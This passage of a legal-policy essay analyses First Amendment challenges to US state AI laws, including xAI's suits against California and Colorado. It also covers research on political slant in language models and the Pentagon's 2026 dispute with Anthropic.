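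On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

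### The brief against xAI

In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a brief supporting California. They compare the summaries to an ingredients label and point out that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison at a February hearing, while arguing that the recipe was a trade secret.

xAI had told the appeals court that the Supreme Court defines commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The brief replies that xAI started its quotation one word too late. The Court had written that commercial speech is "usually defined" in this way. xAI also argued that the summaries can't be commercial because it has no business reason to publish them, and would rather not. Tobacco companies have no business reason to print health warnings either.

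The groups also had to distinguish *X Corp.* They argue that AB 587 made platforms explain themselves on political topics in the state's language, while AI developers describe their data in their own words and can add any comment they like. This seems right for most of the 12 topics. The groups are less convincing when they call bias a purely technical matter. Their example, a traffic model trained only on weekday data, is not political, but people also accuse chatbots of political bias, and the legislature's own analysts said the disclosures would help identify biases. California's better answer is that the statute doesn't require developers to say whether their data is biased.

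The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also took California's side. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. It thinks large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that disclosure helps users as citizens as well as customers.

The choice of test matters even if xAI loses. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California and its supporters want the rational-basis version of *Zauderer*, because intermediate scrutiny, which Judge Bernal used, would give companies stronger grounds to challenge later laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the groups, worries that repeated requests for injunctions would make the laws stop and start unpredictably. Another opponent of the suit thinks California will probably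 win but that a loss could do enormous damage.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit, though the court's reasoning could influence later cases on other disclosure laws.

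### What the climate ruling means for safety reports

On 9 November, nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The case is a better guide than most AI cases to how courts will treat mandatory safety reports. Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

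The court treated facts about a company's own operations differently from judgments about risk. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges held that California could probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They compared these figures to product warnings for investors and noted that companies didn't have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

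Companies would also have had to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties. The court thought such reports had too little to do with a company's own business to be commercial speech, and held that this requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

SB 261 will probably fail too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court regarded these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, which companies would have to express within a framework set by the state.

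The ruling may not last. It was a 2–1 decision on preliminary injunctions, and the losing side could ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the requirement to publish plain emissions figures. In his view, information about a company doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

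Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it could not have reached its goal with less interference in speech, and the court said that California could regulate emissions directly. The AI equivalent would be to forbid developers to release dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, instead of asking them for safety plans. A developer that defeats SB 53 on free-speech grounds might therefore strengthen the argument for the kind of law that its industry fought hardest, although such a law would have its own First Amendment problems if it regulated models' output.

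### Which safety duties are most exposed?

A duty to list datasets is the safest of the disclosure duties in this debate, because the developer reports what it has already done and anyone with access to its records could check the report. Trade secrets are the main difficulty, which a legislature can reduce by asking for less detail or letting companies redact. Such a list can also be relevant to catastrophic risk. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, suggests that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that did this could report it when disclosing, as the law requires, whether and why it cleaned its data.

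A duty to publish a safety framework is harder to classify. Much of a framework is factual, such as who approves a release, which tests the company runs, and how it protects its model weights. These statements resemble the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* said might be commercial speech. But the legislature also chose the subject, catastrophic risk, and the company must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. A challenger would compare this to making a platform explain how it decides what counts as extremism.

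That comparison is limited because people disagree politically about what counts as extremism, whereas nobody defends a nerve-gas attack. The disagreement about AI is over how likely models are to help cause one, and the state doesn't tell developers what to conclude. A developer who considers the risk negligible can say so in its framework. But SB 261 didn't tell companies what to think about climate change either, and the court still objected to making them express a judgment at all.

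A duty to publish a verdict on whether a model is dangerous would be the hardest to defend in court. Suppose a law made every developer state, before release, how likely its model was to contribute to a catastrophe. The statement would be a prediction on a subject where experts disagree widely, so the glyphosate ruling, *NetChoice* and the decision on SB 261 would all count against the law. The developer might argue that the state was making it frighten its customers with a number nobody knows how to calculate.

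A legislature could avoid much of this by asking for factual test results, such as "The model answered 140 of our 200 virology questions correctly," rather than judgments, such as "The model is too dangerous to release." Outside experts may learn more from the results, because they can examine the test and reach their own conclusions.

The statutes impose several of these duties at once. The table gives an estimate for each duty, based on the rulings above. No court has decided any of these questions.

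| Duty | Where it appears | Closest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name owners and contact people | RAISE Act | Emissions from a company's own operations | Low |
| Report safety incidents to the state | All three laws | Drug-price reports in *Stolfi* | Low |
| Have an outside auditor check the company | SB 315 | Financial audits | Low if the auditor checks conduct; higher if the law requires a verdict on the model |
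| Publish a safety framework | All three laws | Platform policies in *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk for a new model | SB 53 | Climate-risk reports under SB 261 | Highest of the five |

SB 53 is most vulnerable on the requirement in the last row, that large developers include in their report on a new model a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, and the results. California can reply that the company is describing tests it has already run on its own product, while SB 261 required companies to report how future events in the outside world might affect them. That distinction is strong for test results but weak where the summary includes predictions. If a court struck down the summary requirement, it would have to decide whether the rest of SB 53 could stand without it, as the trial court must now do with SB 253.

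California would also have to show that safety reports are commercial speech. The lawyers defending AB 2013 can say that customers use information about training data when they choose a product. But few people choose a chatbot by its risk of causing a catastrophe, and the people such reports are meant to protect may never buy anything from the developer. The brief in the xAI case cites helpful precedents from other circuits, such as one on labels telling buyers how to dispose of products containing mercury. Those labels protect much more than the buyer. Investors might also want to know about a risk that could bankrupt the company, but on Judge Bennett's view, that wouldn't be enough.

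SB 53 also lacks a track record. In *Sanchez*, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions reduced them by about 7 to 8 percent. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have even less experience to draw on. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the states would have to rely more on arguments about what published safety plans are likely to achieve.

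xAI's other two claims would be harder to make against SB 53. Sokhansanj notes that developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and that the state must leave them out of its public reports. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in some detail, which makes it less open to a charge of vagueness, although a developer could still dispute how much its framework has to say.

New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so its rulings wouldn't bind federal courts there. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered a law requiring social media companies to publish a policy on hateful conduct. The brief in the xAI case cites the decision for the point that factual information about a service's terms is not controversial. A Seventh Circuit ruling is less encouraging for Illinois. In 2006 that court struck down an Illinois law requiring shops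 to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because whether a game deserved the sticker was a matter of opinion. A law that made developers label their own models "dangerous" would have the same problem.

### Watermarks and notices

FIRE's objection to compelled speech also covers watermarks on AI-generated images and notices that someone used AI to make a work. *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case about election deepfakes, is a good example for FIRE. California's law required a label on parody videos in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. In an early ruling, the judge found that the label would have filled the whole screen of the plaintiff's video.

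Supporters of disclosure rules answer that the rules restrain nobody's speech, since the speaker can still say everything he wanted to. The brief in the xAI case quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that commercial speech matters mainly because it informs the audience, so a rule that adds accurate information serves the First Amendment. By that reasoning, California may make a company tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

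Post limits his argument to commercial speech. The limit matters because the New Hampshire driver won even though he, too, was free to say whatever he liked and could have denounced the motto on a bumper sticker. A satirist who makes a video about a governor isn't selling a product, so a compulsory label interferes with political speech even if the label is true.

Required statements can also discourage speech indirectly. A platform that must tell the state every year how it handles "disinformation" may remove more posts to avoid an argument with the attorney general. An AI developer that must answer questions about its chatbot's political answers could restrict those answers for the same reason. A requirement to report the theft of model weights seems less likely to make a developer suppress legitimate speech.

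Hidden watermarks, which only software can read, don't interrupt a video or spoil a joke. Their effect on speech depends largely on the information they contain. A mark that identifies only the AI system shows how someone made a picture, but if it also identifies the user, officials could trace an anonymous political cartoon to its creator.

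## Do AI safety rules favour one political side?

The free-speech objections discussed so far would apply whichever party wrote the rules. Many conservatives object more specifically that rules against bias and misinformation let officials write progressive politics into AI models, and that officials call this "safety" because hardly anyone is against safety. The Trump administration shares this view and has built federal policy on it since early 2025.

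### How "safety" became a suspect word

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI gave critics some grounds for suspicion. One part required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Another directed federal agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits. Because both were in the same order, someone who disliked the second part could reasonably wonder what the first would lead to.

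Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee set out that suspicion in two reports. The first, from February 2024, covered National Science Foundation grants for software that detects misinformation. It quoted a University of Michigan team telling the agency that the team's tool would help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The second, *Censorship's Next Frontier* (December 2024), accused the Biden administration of pressing AI developers to control their models' output, much as it had pressed social media companies to control posts.

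The Michigan quotation is damaging, but it concerns software for sorting social media posts. The second report's evidence about AI models is weaker. Much of it consists of voluntary promises and official calls for fairness. In 2023, for example, leading developers promised the White House that they would research harmful bias. None of these promises or calls required a model to give a particular answer. The worry still has some basis, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may do what it thinks officials want.

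Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He reminded the audience of an AI system that had portrayed George Washington as black. He also said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask who would benefit, a milder form of Andreessen's bootlegger argument.

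In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This describes the institute's work poorly. Its published tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic measured skills in biology, hacking and software engineering, and Lutnick kept biological, chemical and cyber risks among the new centre's tasks. That September the centre did measure political content, and reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did.

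### What Colorado's law required

Colorado's SB 24-205, which covered AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions, is a better example for the critics. It regulated the results AI systems produce and defined which kinds of unequal treatment counted.

Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and give their business customers detailed documentation, according to PPC Land (2026). Those customers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year, though some firms with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from part of this. Anyone who discovered that a system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

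The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of traits such as race, sex, age or religion. National Law Review (2026) reports that the definition excluded using AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Suppose a hospital wants more men to apply for nursing jobs and uses AI to decide where to advertise. The exception would cover that, but it would not obviously cover a system that then gave male applicants extra marks, because that goes beyond widening the pool of applicants.

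### xAI's speech claim

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, calls the law an effort "to embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The company says that it designed its chatbot, Grok, to follow only evidence and reason, and that Colorado would make it promote the state's opinions on racial justice.

According to PPC Land (2026), xAI claims that every choice it makes in building Grok, from selecting training data to writing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), is an editorial judgment. To reduce the risk of discrimination, the company would have to retrain the model, add restrictions or change the balance of its data, and each of these would alter what Grok says. xAI adds that the diversity exception makes the law favour one viewpoint, because the state penalises or permits unequal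 treatment depending on its purpose.

In the opening pages of its filing, xAI quotes the exception's words about diversity and historical discrimination but leaves out the words about expanding a pool. This makes the exception sound like permission for any discrimination the state likes. The full text is narrower, though it does favour one purpose over others.

The speech claim is weak where the law mattered most. xAI says the law covers Grok because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it to process documents. When a recruiter asks Grok to rank applicants, the ranking is the first step in a hiring decision, and states may forbid discriminatory hiring even when it involves words. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a law against racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being treated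 as a regulation of speech.

xAI's better point is about side effects. Grok is a general-purpose model, so retraining it to rank applicants differently could also change how it answers a student's question about affirmative action. But a developer's duty of care covered only the intended and contracted uses of its system. xAI could have sold a separate version for hiring, or barred customers from using Grok for it, and left the public chatbot alone. That would have cost it some business.

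One clause of Colorado's statute supports xAI more than the main dispute does. The clause exempted ordinary question-answering chatbots from the high-risk category if they had a policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. A chatbot that only discusses race with its users makes no decision about anyone. By requiring developers to adopt a rule about such conversations to qualify for the exemption, Colorado came close to doing what xAI accused it of.

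xAI also objected to the duty to publish information about discrimination risks. It argued that assessing them is an "inherently subjective exercise", so the relaxed test for factual commercial disclosures shouldn't apply. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on climate-risk reports, this looks like a serious argument, although Colorado is in a different circuit. The complaint's remaining claims were that the law regulated business outside Colorado, that its key terms were too vague, and that it violated equal protection.

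### The Justice Department's claim

On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, saying that laws which make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) are illegal. Tech Times attributed the remark about a "radical, far left worldview" to Pam Bondi, but it comes from the same statement by Dhillon.

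The department's complaint relied on equal protection, the one kind of claim that gave it an automatic right to join the case. The department argued first that Colorado compelled discrimination. If a company can be liable because its system's results differ between groups, the department said, it has to look at those groups and adjust the system until the difference disappears, and where jobs or university places are limited, helping one group means hurting another. The department also argued that the diversity exception authorised discrimination without the strong justification that the constitution requires.

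The department illustrated the first part with a hiring algorithm that happens to disadvantage white applicants because it favours postcodes or names more common among minorities. It said the Colorado law would require the company to recalibrate the algorithm in favour of white people. The example shows that the law's main duty protected white applicants too, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the law served a far-left worldview. The company also wouldn't need to give anyone points for being white, because it could stop the system from using names and postcodes.

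Colorado's duty of reasonable care still raises a legal problem, because it could have led a cautious company either to remove an irrelevant criterion, which is usually legally safe, or to change the results to get the right racial mix, which is not. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), American employment law has let workers challenge a test that excludes one race more than another, unless the test is related to the job. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better on it.

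How far the law would have done so depends on the word "unlawful" in its definition. The department said the law imposed liability on "statistics alone". Colorado could have replied that a gap between groups counts only if some other law already forbids it, so an accurate and job-related test would be allowed. That reading would have narrowed the law considerably, but it also strengthens FIRE's argument that the state didn't need a new law. PPC Land notes that a discrimination case over Workday's hiring software is already moving through the federal courts under existing civil-rights statutes.

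President Trump's order of December 2025 also claimed that the Colorado law might "force AI models to produce false results". That is plausible in some cases. A lender's model might predict defaults more accurately by using information that correlates with race, and removing that information would make its predictions worse. In other cases the bias is itself the error. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

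### A suit that Colorado never answered

The state has not defended the law in court. By mid-November 2026, the docket reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no answer from Colorado and no brief on the constitutional questions. CNA reported that the attorney general's office declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the suit.

When Colorado's legislature was considering the bill in 2024, its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said that many algorithms "have biases baked in" that lead to discrimination in housing and hiring. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, which called the harms "real and documented" and criticised the state for another delay. But the officials who would have had to defend the law also had doubts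 about it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with "reservations", and Attorney General Phil Weiser said in August 2025 that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional, though some reports said the court had blocked it. Under the order, Weiser can't begin enforcing SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

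The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite left out the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objects in EPIC (2026) that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and gives individuals no right to sue.

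xAI can still amend its complaint, though it will have less to challenge. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general proposed rules for the new law on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Because the pause also covers the new law, the state may be unable to enforce it for some time after it takes effect in January 2027.

*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

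### How far left are the models?

The complaint that safety rules favour one side would matter less if models' answers were politically neutral. Several studies have found that the answers lean left, although estimates of how far differ, and the studies tested models that companies have since replaced.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained further on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people.

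Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Five base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, scored near the middle. This suggests that the later training adds the slant, but the base models' answers were often incoherent, and random answers would also average out near the middle. Rozado also fine-tuned one model to the left and another to the right with modest amounts of data, showing that a developer can easily choose the direction.

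*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers to the same political statements depending on the wording and on whether they had to choose from fixed options. Few people ask a chatbot to choose from options like "strongly agree", so political test scores may be a poor guide to the answers people actually get.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) avoided this problem by asking people to judge ordinary written answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, about 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents rated Google's models as closest to neutral and xAI's as also leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers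 as less slanted. The study measures what people perceive, so an accurate answer that pleases one party would also count as slanted.

Developers can't assume that training a model for truth will also make it politically balanced. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They trained some only to prefer true statements to false ones, using data on everyday facts and science that was meant to be apolitical. These reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones, especially on climate, energy and labour unions. The data may contain a hidden slant, or the models may pick up something in how such statements are usually phrased.

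None of this shows that regulation caused the slant. Santurkar and colleagues found it in models from 2022 and earlier, before Biden's order and Colorado's law, and the Colorado law's duty to prevent discrimination never took effect. The companies' own choices and the text they train on are more likely causes. Companies' choices can move a model in either direction. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that changes to Grok's instructions had shifted its answers to the right on more than half of 41 political questions.

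The findings support conservatives' worry about political slant in widely used models, because a developer can change a model's slant cheaply and without anyone noticing. A government with power over developers' choices could do the same.

### Neutral answers by government order

The Trump administration responded to the slant with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a July 2025 executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order calls DEI a destructive ideology and lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that models should not incorporate.

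The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It can refuse to buy software that lectures its staff, just as it can choose the textbooks for a military academy. The order accordingly says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public. It also lets vendors comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and similar documents, which is less intrusive than testing their models' answers.

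The list of disfavoured ideas is harder to defend, because a neutral rule would apply to bias from any side and the order names only ideas from one. The order could also affect other customers, since a developer with a large government contract might alter the model it sells to everyone. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to make an organisation adopt the government's opinions outside the funded programme. A developer could rely on that decision if an agency demanded changes to its public chatbot, but would have a much weaker case if the agency asked only for a separate version for government use.

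The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act directly on the public versions of AI models. Trump's December order told the commission to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the commission also intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models deceptive.

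This theory is sound in a narrow form. If a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one candidate, customers have paid for something they didn't get. The commission would need to identify the promise and show that it was false and mattered to buyers, as it would with a claim about a battery.

A broader version would treat bias as deceptive even when the company had promised nothing. The commission would then have to decide what counts as an unbiased answer on abortion or immigration, and penalise developers whose models answered differently. xAI said Colorado was doing something close to this. Under a less friendly administration, xAI would be exposed too, because it publicly claims that Grok answers without ideological bias, and the study by Westwood and colleagues could serve as evidence against it.

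xAI's complaint contains the best argument against the broader theory. It quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *Moody* about letting the government change private speech "to achieve its own conception of speech nirvana". The Court was writing about a Texas law that tried to stop social media companies from suppressing conservative views. Texas wanted a fairer balance of opinion on the platforms, and the Court said that a state may not pursue that aim by changing what private companies choose to say. If a chatbot's answers are speech, the rule protects a left-leaning developer from Washington as well as a right-leaning one from Colorado.

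The R Street Institute, which warned conservatives before the commission's plan was known, would leave the problem of slant to competition between models. It also argues that pressure to avoid certain subjects makes a model less trustworthy in general, an argument that counts against rules from either party. Competition is a reasonable remedy for slant because users can compare several chatbots on the same question, but it works slowly if most people use whichever one came with their phone.

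The Cato Institute worries about the informal powers over frontier developers that the government has acquired in the name of security. Because no statute limits these powers to the most dangerous uses, Cato thinks this administration or a later one could use them to punish a company whose model it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation. A conservative who accepts these powers because of who holds them today has to expect the other party to hold them later.

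### Laws about disasters and the two parties

Defenders of catastrophic-risk laws reply that the bias dispute has nothing to do with those laws. A developer can comply with SB 53 and still train a model to be as conservative or progressive as the developer wants. However, xAI's arguments against Colorado's disclosure requirements could also be used against SB 53's.

Politicians also don't divide neatly by party over AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium. According to EPIC, they included Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, while the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opposes diversity programmes, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing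 that developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release.

The Senate vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because many opponents of the moratorium were defending state laws on child safety or deepfakes. Hawley's bill is stronger evidence, because it is much stricter than SB 53 and there is little reason to suspect Hawley of wanting to put progressive politics into chatbots.

Critics can still argue that a harmless law makes it easier to pass a worse one. Andreessen predicted this in 2023, and nobody can rule it out. Colorado moved in the opposite direction when its Democratic-led legislature wrote a duty about fairness, found it unworkable and dropped it.

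### Does AI safety revive content moderation?

In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the conservative newsletter The Dossier made the argument in its strongest terms. It claimed that the people who once persuaded technology companies to police speech had "pivoted" to AI safety and wanted to bring back the old controls on speech.

The article does document some connections, through a political group called the Guardrails Alliance, which it says had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and a related nonprofit. It names the executive director as Shaunna Thomas, a longtime progressive organiser, and the co-founder as Leah Hunt-Hendrix, an oil heiress who funds progressive causes. Thomas reportedly complained in a November 2025 online essay that "oligarchs" such as Elon Musk had dismantled trust and safety teams, and called for "democratic government regulation". If the article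 is right, at least one leader of a group campaigning on AI also wants more content moderation.

The article's other claims are inferences. It says that the AI safety movement as a whole seeks "legally enforceable authority over dissidents", but it cites no bill, draft or demand that would give anyone such authority. It calls the Guardrails Alliance one of several "pro-censorship" organisations and doesn't name the others. The phrase "censorship apparatus" is the newsletter's description of what Thomas wants, not hers. The article gives no support for its warning that people might one day be banished online for denying that the chatbot Claude is a real person.

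The newsletter itself reports, citing Axios, that AI safety groups had spent $48 million on both Democratic and Republican races, which suggests that they are not working for one party. It also accepts that protecting people from unlawful discrimination is a proper aim of AI policy, and Colorado gave that as the aim of its law.

The newsletter's claims about the past are better supported. Twitter did remove posts that contradicted official health guidance during the pandemic, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressured his company over such content. This history gives people reason to ask what officials could demand under a new safety rule.

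Content moderation and weapons safeguards share some tools, and sometimes staff, inside the same AI companies. Developers stop models from helping with weapons partly by using classifiers, programs that read a conversation and block it if it matches a forbidden category. A company could use the same method to block questions about vaccines or gender.

The civil-liberties question is who chooses which categories of answers are forbidden. Under SB 53, the developer chooses, and the state can ask only how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A law requiring chatbots to block "health misinformation" would let officials choose, and conservatives would be right to call it a return to the disputes of 2020. The same objection would apply if the FTC required chatbots to block "woke" answers.

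## Could powers created for safety be used against critics and citizens?

Some critics of AI safety rules fear that officials with discretion over AI companies will use that power against companies they dislike. They also fear that limiting AI training would require monitoring who uses computing power, and that an international halt would mean coercing countries that refuse to join. These objections would still apply if courts decided that a chatbot's answers aren't speech, because a government can ruin an AI company without restricting what its model writes. It can cancel contracts, refuse an export licence or warn customers away.

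Byrne, the lawyer who fights foreign internet regulators, was responding to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for AI companies to slow down together, at first voluntarily and later by law. He thinks history shows the state is probably the worst custodian of powerful publishing and data-analysis technology. He is especially hostile to "embedded evaluators", outsiders from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under Amodei's plan, they would work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees and report on whether the companies keep their safety promises. Byrne compares them to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry group that, according to the House Judiciary Committee, pressed Twitter to silence Donald Trump.

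The comparison is loose, because that group dealt with what people posted and the evaluators would examine training and safety practices. But an evaluator who can see how a company trains its model can also see how it teaches the model to discuss abortion. A law creating such evaluators would need to limit what they may report and to whom.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, fears that existential risks will be used to justify a world government. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that world government is people's default answer to every such risk. For AI, he described one that would control all computers and log every keystroke in case somebody programmed something dangerous. Thiel links this to the Antichrist, who he thinks would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Douthat pointed out that such a ruler would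 welcome Palantir's data-analysis software.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom many people worried about AI have read, had already described something more intrusive than Thiel's keystroke logger. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A handful of murderers could then destroy city after city, so the police would have to stop every one of them in advance.

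Bostrom's extreme solution to a technology that would by default destroy civilisation is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He admits that such a system could help a despot and make a tyranny permanent. He doesn't recommend building it, and he leaves open whether such a technology can be invented. But if it can, he thinks civilisation would need both extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance.

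The argument requires watching everybody only if the dangerous technology is cheap. Frontier models still need enormous data centres, which are much easier to watch than people.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence for the first fear comes from a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the terms technically.

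In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security, such as through sabotage. He also threatened nearly the opposite, to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE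 COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

Anthropic sued, and in August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

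The government couldn't prove that. The two restrictions had applied for about two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. In it he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and he wrote it after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

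More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In a brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers in public.

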